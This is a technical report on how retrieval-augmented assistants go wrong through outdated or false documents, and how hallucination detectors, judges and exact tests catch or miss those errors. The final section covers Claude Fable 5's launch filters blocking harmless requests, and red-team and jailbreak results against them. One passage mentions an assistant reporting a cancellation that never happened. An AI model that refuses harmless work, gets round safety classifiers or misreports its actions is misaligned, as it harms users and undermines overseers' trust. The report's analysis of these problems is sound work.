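Retrieved pages can contain false statements even when no attacker has tampered with them. A company's own files may include expired rules, badly converted tables and pages that contradict each other, and most guardrails miss these errors.

### Faults at each step

Errors can enter a RAG system when it prepares its documents and when it searches them. *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024) gives an early account of how these systems fail. It studied a tool for reviewing research papers, a tutor for a university course, and a test system with about 4,000 biomedical documents.

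Parsing converts each file to plain text, for example by extracting the text from a PDF or, for the course tutor, transcribing lecture videos. This can destroy the layout. If the shop lists its refund periods in a table, parsing may run the columns together, so that the 30-day period for furniture seems to apply to electronics.

Splitting cuts the text into chunks. Barnett and colleagues warn that some questions can't be answered if the chunks are too small, and that large chunks add noise to the answers. A badly placed cut can also separate related text, such as a refund rule and the sentence that excludes sale items.

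Indexing converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores both in a database. A typical fault is an old chunk that stays in the index after someone corrects the page.

Retrieval converts the question into an embedding too, and looks for the chunks closest to it. The usual measure for a question *A* and a chunk *B* is the cosine of the angle between them,

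cos *θ* = *A* · *B* / (‖*A*‖ ‖*B*‖).

A search may rank the right chunk just below the cutoff or the wrong version above it. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that when a policy changes from 30 days to 60, both versions are almost equally similar to a question about it. *Knowledge Graph RAG* (2026) gives the example of a building contract that specified Grade 25 concrete in 2020 but, after amendments, requires Grade 40. A search for the required grade finds both the original clause and the amendments.

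Barnett and colleagues list seven ways a system that answers questions from retrieved documents can fail. Three occur before the model answers: no document contains the answer, the right document ranks too low, or the system drops it when trimming the results to fit the prompt. The other four occur in the answering step, where the model can miss the answer in the text, fail to follow the requested format, give the wrong level of detail or leave something out. They did not measure how often each failure occurs, and their list does not include documents that give a wrong answer.

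### Missing evidence and misused evidence

When a RAG system gives a wrong answer, its developers need to find out whether the search failed to supply the evidence or the model misused it. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieved text as sufficient if it supports a plausible, definite answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country he lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille.

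This test doesn't require knowing the right answer, so an application can use it on live questions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult examples, which is compatible with a true rate of about 87% to 96%.

Joren and colleagues then used these labels to sort the answers of several models on three sets of questions. Even with sufficient context, the models usually gave more wrong answers than refusals, so better retrieval alone would not have fixed the problem. With insufficient context, leading models still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly, partly by drawing on their training and partly by guessing on questions with few possible answers.

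Retrieval also made the models less likely to decline to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%. Some of this drop is an improvement, because retrieval also increased the number of correct answers. These models date from 2024, so current ones may decline at different rates.

By design, a context can be sufficient under this definition even if the answer it contains is wrong. The definition can be used to distinguish missing evidence from misused evidence, but not to detect false evidence that is complete and used correctly.

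### A refund policy that passes every check

Suppose the shop cut its refund window from 30 days to 14 for orders placed after January 2026, but its knowledge base still contains both the old and new policy pages. At the end of March, a customer asks whether she can return a lamp she bought 20 days ago. Retrieval finds only the old page, and the assistant quotes it exactly: "You can get a refund within 30 days of purchase." She is six days too late, but the reply passes all the shop's checks.

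- The format check passes because the reply is a complete sentence of permitted length. If the application stored the refund period as a number, 30 would be a valid value.
- The toxicity check passes because the sentence is polite.
- The relevance check passes because both the page and the reply are about refund periods, which is what she asked about.
- The groundedness check passes because the reply matches the retrieved page word for word.

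The document would also pass a check on its origin. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), a study of AI agents' stored memories, makes this point about an organization's own revoked policy, which is genuine and comes from a trusted source.

More accurate checks would not help. In January, the same reply to the same question, based on the same page, would have been correct. A groundedness check that receives only those three texts gets identical inputs in January and March, so it must return the same result both times. A check that compares an answer with its source can't find a fault in the source. If the model had answered "14 days", the groundedness check would even have flagged the correct reply.

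To catch the error, a check needs information from outside the retrieved page, such as the date the policy expired or the text of the new one.

### Outdated documents

A model might still ignore an outdated page if it already has the correct information. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested this with 317 pieces of official guidance, since reversed, on medicine, law, software and online platform policies. They counted a failure only when a model answered correctly on its own but wrongly after receiving one outdated document.

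OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 83 of the medical questions correctly on its own, but got 74 of those wrong when given an outdated document. It was misled less often in law (12 of 46), software (2 of 18) and platform policy (2 of 15), although the last figure is compatible with a true rate from 4% to 38%. Ahmed and colleagues do not state whether they told GPT-5.5 to follow the document, which could have greatly affected these results. In medicine, an outdated document without that instruction overturned 30% of correct answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 37% from Qwen2.5 7B. When the prompt said to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%.

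The shop's assistant is probably more vulnerable to outdated data than these models. They had learned the current medical advice and still gave answers that departed from it. A general-purpose model is unlikely to have learned a small shop's refund policy, so nothing in its training would contradict the old page.

An outdated document can still mislead a model when the current one is also in the prompt. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built questions from facts that had changed between versions of Wikipedia. They gave models one current passage and two on-topic but unhelpful ones, then added an outdated passage. Llama 3.1 70B's correct answers fell from 93% to 81% and its wrong answers rose from 4% to 15%; it declined to answer the rest. For Qwen2.5 7B, correct answers fell from 77% to 54%. This happened even though the prompt included the current date, the date of every passage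 and an instruction to prefer the newest.

The order of the passages also affected accuracy. With the newest first, Llama 70B got 88% right and Qwen 41%. With the oldest first, Llama got 74% and Qwen 62%. A developer would have to test the order again after changing models.

A model that classifies a document as outdated may not act on that classification when answering questions. When Ahmed and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to classify medical documents, it labelled all 87 outdated ones as superseded, along with 39 of the 87 current ones. But when it was instructed to follow the outdated documents, it failed on 35 of the 53 questions it had answered correctly without them.

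### False and conflicting documents

Retrieved pages can also contain plain errors. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changed one statement in a passage so that it supported a specific wrong answer, and tested 15 systems on these passages with two prompts. The strict prompt told the systems to treat the documents as the main authority even when they seemed mistaken, while the soft prompt let them override the documents with their own knowledge. The table shows how often the systems switched from a correct answer to the planted one on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, averaged over three positions of the false statement.

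| System | Misled, strict prompt | Misled, soft prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 20% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16% | 6% |
| All seven commercial-API systems | 22% | 10% |
| Four open models, 7 to 9 billion parameters | 37% | 25% |
| Four models trained to use search | 48% | 38% |

Each rate covers only the questions that system had answered correctly on its own, so small differences between systems mean little. The effect of the prompt is clearer because it appeared in every comparison. On this question set, the strict prompt also did not meaningfully improve accuracy with unaltered passages, where the average for each group of systems differed by half a percentage point or less between the two prompts. In a separate test of two smaller models, Zhou and colleagues found no clear evidence that the strict prompt helped the models use correct documents to fix their own mistakes.

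Developers often tell an assistant to answer only from the supplied documents, because this prevents invented answers. It probably also improves groundedness scores, but in this experiment similar instructions made systems more likely to repeat a false statement. The shop can't simply switch to the soft prompt, though, because the model has no reliable knowledge of its own about the shop's policies.

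Duplicate files may make the problem worse. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) reports that repeated paraphrases of a claim can override what a model learned in training, and that evidence placed early tends to anchor the answer. If the old 30-day refund rule also appears in an FAQ, an email template and a staff handbook, the model may receive three passages with that rule and only one with the 14-day rule.

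### Using dates to choose the right version

Correcting the source works well when possible. In Ahmed and colleagues' medical test, six open models received the current document instead of the outdated one. Four gave the current answer to all 87 questions, and the other two missed one each. The shop could therefore solve most of its problem by removing the old page from the index.

However, a customer who bought a lamp on 20 January and asks about it on 10 February is still entitled to the old 30 days. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) recommends retiring old facts instead of deleting them. Its system stores when each fact became valid, when it stopped being valid and what replaced it. An ordinary search returns only current facts.

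Many knowledge bases record only when someone last changed a document. Ahmed and colleagues tested a ranking rule that uses this kind of date:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text mentions replacing an earlier version.

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest document in the index to 1 for the newest. If the old refund page has a similarity of 0.80 and the new one 0.78, the old page ranks first on similarity alone. With recency included, the new page ranks first by 0.89 to 0.40, even without the bonus. But if someone re-uploads the old page and it gets the later date, the old page ranks first by 0.90 to 0.39.

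With correct dates, this rule reduced by 4.6 to 10 percentage points the share of correct answers that turned wrong in law and medicine, but it remained between 53% and 61%. Without dates, the rule made little difference. With wrong dates, it never selected the current document.

Favoring recent documents can also push out useful ones. When Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for age to their search engine, the share of searches with an outdated document in the top five results fell from 88% to 50%, but the share with a current, relevant document in the top five also fell, from 87% to 70%. *NuggetIndex* (2026) explains that a document's date is a poor guide to whether its facts are still true, because a page written in 2018 may contain a fact that stays true until 2022.

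Large models are much better at recognizing that guidance has expired when the text says when it stops applying than when it gives only the guidance's date. Ahmed and colleagues showed models 50 pieces of old guidance twice each, once with a current date when the guidance still applied and once with a later date when it no longer did. A perfect model would switch answers all 50 times. Given only the dates, Qwen2.5 72B switched 6 times and Llama 3.1 70B 7 times. When the text said when the guidance stopped applying, they switched 50 and 47 times. The smaller versions of both models improved much less.

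A search engine can use expiry dates as well. *TimelyRAG* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the date in a question lies from the period in which a rule applied. For a lamp bought on 10 March, the distance is 0 days for the shop's new policy and 38 for the old one, which ended on 31 January. For a lamp bought on 20 January, it is 0 for the old policy and 12 for the new one. The system combines this distance with similarity to the question, and gives the distance more weight when the question mentions a date.

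The method was tested on 12,000 synthetic questions about amended laws, company policies, university rules and terms of service. The measure was nDCG@5, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards placing the right documents near the top of the first five results. Ordinary keyword search scored 0.21 and the method scored 0.28. Removing every document whose dates didn't fit the question scored 0.17, worse than keyword search, which ignores dates. This may be because a filter removes the right document if its date is misread, whereas a ranking only moves it down. A filter with perfect information about dates still scored only 0.33, so most of the difficulty in this test came from something other than dates.

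All these methods depend on someone recording when a rule ends. Giving each document a named owner is a sensible way to make that happen, but none of these experiments measured whether having an owner reduces errors.

### Detecting conflicts and declining to answer

If retrieval returns both refund pages, software can look for the contradiction before the model answers. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* describes ConflictRAG, a system that uses a trained classifier to detect contradictions and sort them into disagreements of fact, time or opinion. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) proposes telling the user that the sources disagree, so that a customer could ask a member of staff. *VersionRAG* (2025) tracks versions and the changes between them, so a question about one version of a program gets an answer from that version's manual. According to *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*,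 VersionRAG answered 90% of questions correctly on a test of this kind, compared with 58% for ordinary RAG. However, a shop's help pages may lack the version numbers that software manuals usually carry.

Conflict detection can't help when the search returns only one side of the conflict. In the refund example, the assistant received a single page, so there was no contradiction to detect. To catch the conflict, the shop would have to check the whole knowledge base for contradictions, ideally whenever someone adds a page.

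An application can also decline to answer when it lacks sufficient context. Models still answer many such questions correctly, so declining all of them would lose those answers. Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of whether it was right, and declined when the combined score was too low. For Gemini, GPT and Gemma models, this raised the share of correct answers among the questions answered by up to 2 to 10%. The threshold can be stricter for medical advice than for casual questions.

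For the shop, this rule would help only if the search found both refund pages. Two contradictory pages with no dates count as insufficient context, so the assistant might pass the question to a person. If the search found only the old page, the context would count as sufficient and the customer would get the wrong answer.

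## Experiments on catching wrong answers in real time

Even when the search returns the right refund page, the assistant can misread it or add details that aren't on any page. Several kinds of detector look for these errors before the customer finishes reading the reply. Each compares the answer with something different, such as the retrieved text or the model's other answers to the same question, and that comparison determines which errors it can find.

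### Checking claims against supplied text

A groundedness check splits the answer into claims, for example "you have 14 days" and "we refund the delivery fee". A model trained to decide whether one text implies another (natural language inference) then labels each claim as supported, contradicted or not mentioned. A strict check flags the answer if any claim is contradicted or not mentioned.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, distinguish two rules that developers often confuse. For an answer *a* and a reference text *R*:

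- Faithfulness flags *a* if *R* fails to support any claim in it.
- Factual correctness flags *a* only if *R* contradicts a claim, or if a specific claim is false.

Suppose the reply correctly states both the 14-day limit and that the shop closes on Sundays. If the help page doesn't mention Sundays, the first rule flags the reply and the second passes it. The first rule is easier to automate because it needs only the two texts, while the second needs some other way to find out what is true.

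Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers to general-knowledge questions by the second rule. According to the paper's error counts, an inference model that applied the first rule flagged 94% of the correct answers. This was partly because the answers were longer than the reference texts, which were very short and often just a name. A full help page would support more of a reply's content.

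Some systems copy passages from source documents so that they can check them without inference. *EvidenT* (2026) describes a company assistant that extracts passages from the documents, matches word sequences to confirm that the passages appear there, and then writes its answer from them. The matching takes negligible time, and the whole process averages about 12 seconds, compared with 10 for ordinary RAG. Matching guarantees that the passages are genuine, but the model can still misstate them in the final answer.

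### Sampling several answers

A model with no reliable information on a question often gives a different answer each time it is asked. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) call answers that are wrong and arbitrary in this way "confabulations". Their method measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning.

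The application asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. A language model then groups the answers, putting two together if each implies the other, so "14 days" and "two weeks" belong to one group. If *P*(*C*ᵢ | *x*) is the probability that an answer to question *x* falls in group *C*ᵢ, the semantic entropy is

SE(*x*) = −Σᵢ *P*(*C*ᵢ | *x*) ln *P*(*C*ᵢ | *x*).

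The simplest version estimates each probability as the group's share of the answers. Suppose the shop's model answers a question about returning a lamp ten times, with "14 days" seven times, "30 days" twice and "28 days" once. The semantic entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80.

Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and ten with different meanings would give ln 10, or 2.30. The application can decline to answer when the result is above a threshold.

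Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models on five sets of questions. They report the AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated from the exact wording. These results are weak evidence about RAG systems because the researchers withheld the source passages from the models. They did so because the models made too few errors to study when given the passages.

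Ten answers cost about ten times as much as one, though the application can generate them in parallel. Grouping them adds work because the software compares each new answer with one member of every existing group, in both directions. This takes 18 comparisons if all ten answers agree and up to 90 if they all differ. For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split the answer into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. This requires many more model calls, probably too many for a live chat.

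The method can also separate compatible answers. In one example, some answers gave the full launch date of a television service and others gave only the year. The method put them in different groups and treated the model as uncertain.

### The model's own confidence

A model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and an application can use these probabilities to estimate confidence without generating anything more. A common formula is the geometric mean,

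confidence = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

If a reply has four tokens with probabilities of 0.90, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.98, its confidence is 0.76. In a 20-token reply where the number of days has a probability of 0.40 and every other token has 0.98, confidence is 0.94, so one doubtful number barely affects the score. A low probability can also simply mean that the model could have phrased the same fact differently.

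This method adds almost no delay, but the model's provider has to make the probabilities available. It works better on short answers than on long ones, as the next experiment shows.

### Flagging invented names during generation

Activation probes can be used to look for invented facts as well as misuse. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, while a model was still writing.

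Five open models first wrote long answers full of specific details. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, then marked each entity as supported or not. The probe learned from these labels to score every token, and an entity's score is the highest score of any token in it. This suits phrases such as "born in 2002", where only the last digits may be wrong.

The table shows the AUROC of three methods on answers from Llama 3.3 70B.

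| Test | Token entropy (a confidence measure) | Semantic entropy | Simple probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short trivia answers | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Long medical answers | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 |

A stronger version, which also adds small trainable parts to the model, reached 0.90 on long factual answers. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of genuine entities, it caught 72% of invented ones. In a reply with 30 names and dates, three of them invented, this version would raise about two correct flags and three false ones. Obeso and colleagues conclude that the probes are not yet reliable enough for production.

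Another experiment stopped the model whenever a token's score passed a threshold. Without this intervention, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of a set of difficult factual questions, and fewer than 30% of its attempts were correct. Stopping it often enough to reduce false answers by a useful amount also prevented about half of the correct ones.

Some of the probe's apparent errors are probably errors in the labels. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with Claude's label on 84% of them, which is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 71% to 92%. When Obeso and colleagues planted false details in Wikipedia passages, the labelling process caught 81% of the false details and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

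A probe adds little delay. *HalluGuard* (2026) reports that calculating a score from internal states takes less than a millisecond per query once the model has run. But a streaming detector may need several more tokens before it reacts. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), a detector that accumulates evidence from token to token flagged false passages an average of 11 to 13 tokens after they began, compared with 31 for one that scored each token separately. These averages exclude passages that the detectors missed.

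A company that uses a closed model can't attach a probe to it, but it can pass the finished text through an open model that has one. Obeso and colleagues found that probes usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC on text from other models. The extra pass takes time, and running two detectors at once can slow both. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), running two together took 1.33 times as long as running the slower one alone.

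### LLM judges

An LLM judge's verdicts depend heavily on the rule in its instructions. Valjakka and colleagues gave seven judges the question, the answer and a reference answer. The table shows the results for two of them, calculated from the paper's error counts.

| Judge | Rule in the instructions | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Faithfulness | 99% | 76% |
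| GPT-5.4 | Factual correctness | 88% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Faithfulness | 89% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Factual correctness | 86% | 11% |

GPT-5.4 applied the faithfulness rule almost literally and flagged correct answers for adding true details, while Claude Opus 4.7 applied it more loosely. In a separate test with GPT-5-mini, changing the rule made a detectable difference, but changing the length of the instructions did not. Clear instructions don't make a weak judge reliable, though. Llama 3 8B missed 65% of wrong answers with the factual-correctness rule.

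These judges had the reference answers, which an application doesn't have for a live question. A judge in production must rely on retrieved text or its own training, so its error rates could be considerably higher.

Much of a judge's delay comes from writing an explanation. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) timed a small judge that writes about 36 words before its verdict. The median request took 404 milliseconds, or 293 with faster serving software. Processing requests in batches of 32 reduced the average to 37 milliseconds per request, but that figure measures capacity rather than how long one user waits. This judge looked for prompt injections, but a groundedness judge of the same size that wrote an equally long explanation would probably take about as long, or longer if it had more text to read.

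### Accuracy and human agreement

Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues (2026), in *SIRIN*, compared several families of detector on the same answers, which Qwen3-4B had written from supplied passages.

| Detector | What it needs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B as judge, untrained | Text only | 0.64 |
| Combined confidence scores | Signals from the answering model | 0.69 |
| Best activation probe | Internal states and labelled examples | 0.78 |
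| GPT-5.4-mini as judge, untrained | Text only | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-4B as judge, trained | Text and labelled examples | 0.87 |

The trained judge is the most accurate here, but it was trained on labelled examples from the same kind of task. A developer without such examples would do better with a capable general model than with a small untrained one.

Tests with planted errors make detectors look much better than they are. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) compared sets of errors that models made on their own with a test set in which a model had deliberately written false answers. Each cell below shows the share of unfaithful answers caught, then the share of faithful answers wrongly flagged. The second figure is calculated from the paper's published scores.

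| Detector | Planted errors (HaluEval) | Natural errors, short passages (RAGTruth) | Natural errors, longer passages (TRIVIA+) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% / 12% | 92% / 73% | 73% / 23% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 87% / 24% | 86% / 21% | 82% / 29% |
| Mistral 7B, trained on labelled answers | 99% / 0.1% | 70% / 9% | 77% / 30% |

The trained Mistral model was nearly perfect on planted errors, probably because deliberately false answers have a recognizable style. On natural errors in longer passages, it wrongly flagged nearly a third of the faithful answers. Newer models also have trouble with natural errors. On the question-answering part of RAGTruth, Parchiev and colleagues' trained judge had an F1 of 71%, compared with 67% for Mistral.

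Every detector did worse on long passages. The judge's F1 on TRIVIA+ fell from 71% for passages under 1,000 characters to 62% for those over 5,000, and Mistral's fell from 73% to 50%. Some of this drop could be because the share of unfaithful answers differed between the length groups.

People also disagree about which answers are wrong, which limits how well any detector can score. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

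κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of items on which two people agree and *p*ₑ the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The two annotators in Valjakka and colleagues' study had a kappa of 0.81, which corresponds to agreement on about 90% of answers. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the main annotator on 88% when it used the matching rule. A judge that exceeded 90% on such labels might only have learned one annotator's habits.

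How much annotators agree depends on how much help they get. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), annotators were given verified answers and supporting evidence, and reached a kappa of 0.94 to 0.98. The annotators for TRIVIA+ had to search long passages, and after two rounds of training a single annotator was right about 77% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore collected up to six votes per sentence. The detectors in the table were 73% to 76% accurate on TRIVIA+, roughly as good as one trained annotator, though the annotators judged individual sentences and the detectors judged whole answers.

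Relabelling can change a detector's score without any change to the detector. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) had two people review items from two summary collections where models disagreed with the original labels. The two reviewers agreed 83% to 87% of the time, and the new labels raised GPT-5 Mini's accuracy by 4.3 percentage points on one collection and 2.3 on the other. But reviewing only the disputed items favors the models, because it misses errors that the models share with the original labels. Labels written by a language model can inflate scores far more. Chen and colleagues found that a judge given a few examples had an F1 of 93% against such labels and 69% against human ones.

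An imperfect detector can still be useful if the application is allowed to decline to answer. Parchiev and colleagues added checks to an assistant that answers questions from stored conversations. Without them, the assistant was right 62.4% of the time. A probe that rejected the 20% of answers it scored as least faithful raised accuracy on the rest to 71.7%. For every 100 questions, it rejected about 15 wrong answers and five right ones. A perfect check that rejected the same number would have removed 20 wrong answers and raised accuracy to 78%. A judge that checked both the stored evidence and the answer raised accuracy to 79.3%, but it declined 36% of questions.

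### Repairing an answer from inside the model

If a probe can detect an error, it might also help to correct it. Two papers from 2026 tested this and got opposite results.

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) gave 500 trivia questions to seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. Output confidence detected wrong answers better than a probe in the five largest models, while the probe was slightly better in the two smallest. For the largest model, Qwen2.5-7B, confidence had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.67 for the probe.

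Roy and colleagues then tried steering, which means adding a fixed list of numbers to a model's internal state to push it in a chosen direction. For the list, they used the average difference between the model's internal states for wrong answers and for right ones. They tried six strengths on each model, and no wrong answer became right.

The paper argues that probes are still useful because they can give a warning before the model writes anything. This early signal was weak, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.66 in the four largest models. The paper reports that it was stronger than the later signal in some models, but none of these results survives correction for multiple tests. The paper says one does, but the correction it names requires a p-value below 0.05/7, or about 0.007, and the smallest reported was 0.012.

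Roy and colleagues' comparison with confidence conflicts less with Obeso and colleagues' results than it seems to. On trivia questions, Obeso and colleagues' simple probe also trailed a confidence measure for an 8-billion-parameter model (0.92 to 0.94), but it led for a 70-billion-parameter one. Obeso and colleagues also trained on about 25,000 answers, while Roy and colleagues had 500 per model. Probes may need larger models or more training data to outperform confidence measures.

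Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, studied a narrower error. Their prompts listed six pairs of words, each a noun and an action, followed by 256 tokens of distracting text and a question about one of the nouns. The right answer was therefore always in the prompt, and the model failed only by choosing the wrong word. A probe read the internal state and chose one of the six actions. If its choice *ĉ* differed from the model's answer *e*, the system added

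*α*‖*h*‖ · unit(*μ*_*ĉ* − *μ*_*e*)

to the internal state *h*. Here *μ*_*c* is the average state for questions whose answer is *c*, "unit" scales the difference to length 1, and *α* sets the strength. The push leads away from the model's answer and toward the probe's.

Accuracy rose in all eight models tested, by an average of 16.8 percentage points (95% interval 6.6 to 28.0). Pythia-1.4B improved from 32% to 75%, while Qwen2.5-14B, which was already right 89% of the time, gained less than one point. Random pushes of the same size corrected far fewer errors.

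The two results are compatible. Both papers tested Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B, so the choice of models can't explain the difference. Roy and colleagues pushed the model in the same direction for every question, from "wrong" toward "right" in general. That direction carries no information about which name or date is correct, so it can't supply the author of a book if the model never learned who wrote it. In the word-pair task, the model had just read the answer and the probe could often identify it, so each push was toward a specific answer. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that a different kind of intervention might have worked.

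Ravulapalli and colleagues found that a probe's confidence predicted errors no better than the model's own confidence. Checking whether the probe and the model chose the same answer improved error prediction, raising AUROC by 0.079.

The repair can make a correct answer wrong when the probe is mistaken. The models kept between 64% and 97% of their correct answers. The method might help an assistant that confuses two orders listed in the same prompt. It is less promising when a later passage replaces a refund rule, because the probe did little better than guessing among the listed words when a later line overwrote an earlier pair.

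### Errors these detectors miss

Sampling can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. If all ten sampled answers are "30 days", the semantic entropy is 0, the same as if all ten were correct, and the model's confidence is probably high too. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such errors from the scope of their method. A groundedness check can catch them if the current page is in the prompt, but not if the source itself is wrong.

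The checks miss omissions because they examine only the claims an answer contains. Suppose the help page allows returns within 14 days except for sale items, and the assistant tells a customer who bought a lamp on sale that she has 14 days to return it. The page supports the 14-day limit, so a check that takes claims one at a time may find nothing wrong. To catch the omission, a check would have to list the page's conditions and identify which ones this customer needs to know.

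Probes that detect invented entities can miss false connections between real things. If the assistant swaps the refund periods for furniture and electronics, its reply is wrong even though every name and number in it is real. Obeso and colleagues call these relational errors and list them as a limit of their method.

An assistant can also report an action that never happened, such as "I've cancelled order 123" after the cancellation tool returned an error. The order number is real and the sentence is fluent. A groundedness check against the help page might flag the sentence whether or not it is true, because the evidence is in the order system and the help page has no information about this order.

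Automatic repair can't fix an error that the detector missed. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that rewrites only flagged answers. It failed to flag 203 answers that people had marked as hallucinated.

### Errors with an exact test

Ordinary code can test for some errors without a judge. It gives the same result every time and, apart from bugs, is never wrong about the property it tests. But that property may be narrower than what the developer cares about.

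| Possible error | Exact test | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A tool call has the wrong format | Compare it with the schema, the written list of permitted fields and types | A valid order number may belong to the wrong order |
| A refund is miscalculated | Recalculate it from the order | The refund rule may be out of date |
| Generated code fails | Run it against tests in an isolated environment | The tests may not cover the faulty case |
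| A reply contains a card number | Match the pattern and verify the check digit | Names and addresses have no fixed pattern |
| A cancellation did not happen | Look up the order's status | The customer may have meant another order |

An exact test, such as a checksum, can reduce false alarms. A 16-digit parcel number looks like many card numbers, but only one in ten random 16-digit numbers passes the checksum that card companies use. Adding the checksum therefore removes about 90% of these false alarms and still catches every correctly written card number of that length.

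Exact tests also make retries more reliable, because the software can check whether the new attempt passes. *GROUND* (2026) describes a system that turns business questions into database queries, validates each query and has the model revise any that fail. Only 9 of 82 questions needed a revision. The system averaged 7.8 seconds per question, compared with 6.1 for a model alone, and most of the extra time came from its longer prompt. A valid query can still answer a different question from the one the user asked, for example by counting cancelled orders as sales.

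Developers can often replace a check that relies on judgment with an exact one by changing what the model writes. The shop could store its refund periods in a database with start and end dates, and have the model supply only the order number. Code would then look up the purchase date, calculate that 20 days had passed, compare that with the 14-day limit and insert the result in the reply. The model would still have to recognize that the customer was asking about a refund.

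## Filters observed on live traffic

How often a filter interrupts ordinary work depends on what people ask, so only counts from real use can measure it. One of the most detailed public records of a filter in use covers Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026. Anthropic changed the model's filters at least three times that summer.

### A launch with a wide safety margin

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners that defend important software. For the public version, Anthropic added classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training one model on another's answers). The cybersecurity classifier follows the two-stage design of Constitutional Classifiers++. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request went to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and the user got a notice.

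Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the classifiers block even though the company considers them probably harmless. The margin for Fable 5 was much larger than in any earlier launch. Anthropic diverted almost every biology question.

A safety margin amounts to a low threshold. Suppose a classifier's score is an accurate probability *p* that a request is harmful. If diverting a harmless request costs *c* and answering a harmful one costs *L*, diverting is the cheaper choice on average when

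*p* > *c* / (*c* + *L*).

If a harmful answer is 99 times as bad as a mistaken diversion, the filter should act on any request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. If it is 9,999 times as bad, the threshold drops to 0.01%. Fallback lowers *c*, the harm of a mistaken diversion, because the user still gets an answer, so a company that offers fallback has a reason to flag more requests. But classifier scores are rarely this accurate, and nobody can reliably quantify the harm of helping someone make a weapon.

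The margin also limits the harm from some jailbreaks. An attack that lowers scores only slightly lets through requests just above the threshold, which are mostly harmless, while clearly dangerous ones stay blocked. Anthropic puts all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June in this minor category.

At launch, Anthropic's evidence that few harmful requests would get through came from red-teaming. According to the *System Card* (2026), an automated attacker completed 5% of a set of short cyber tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7. A public bounty program drew about 100,000 attempts and produced no universal jailbreak, but participants attacked Opus 4.8 protected by similar filters, not Fable 5. The private program on Fable 5 received only 2,000 submissions. Testers from the UK AI Security Institute needed a few hours to get answers to single questions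 about cyberattacks, and about two more days to get the model to carry out several steps of an attack some of the time.

Within a day, customers were complaining that harmless requests were being blocked. Claburn (2026) collected their reports in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to Opus 4.8 on June 10, though it soon got a normal answer. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic a month earlier and called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

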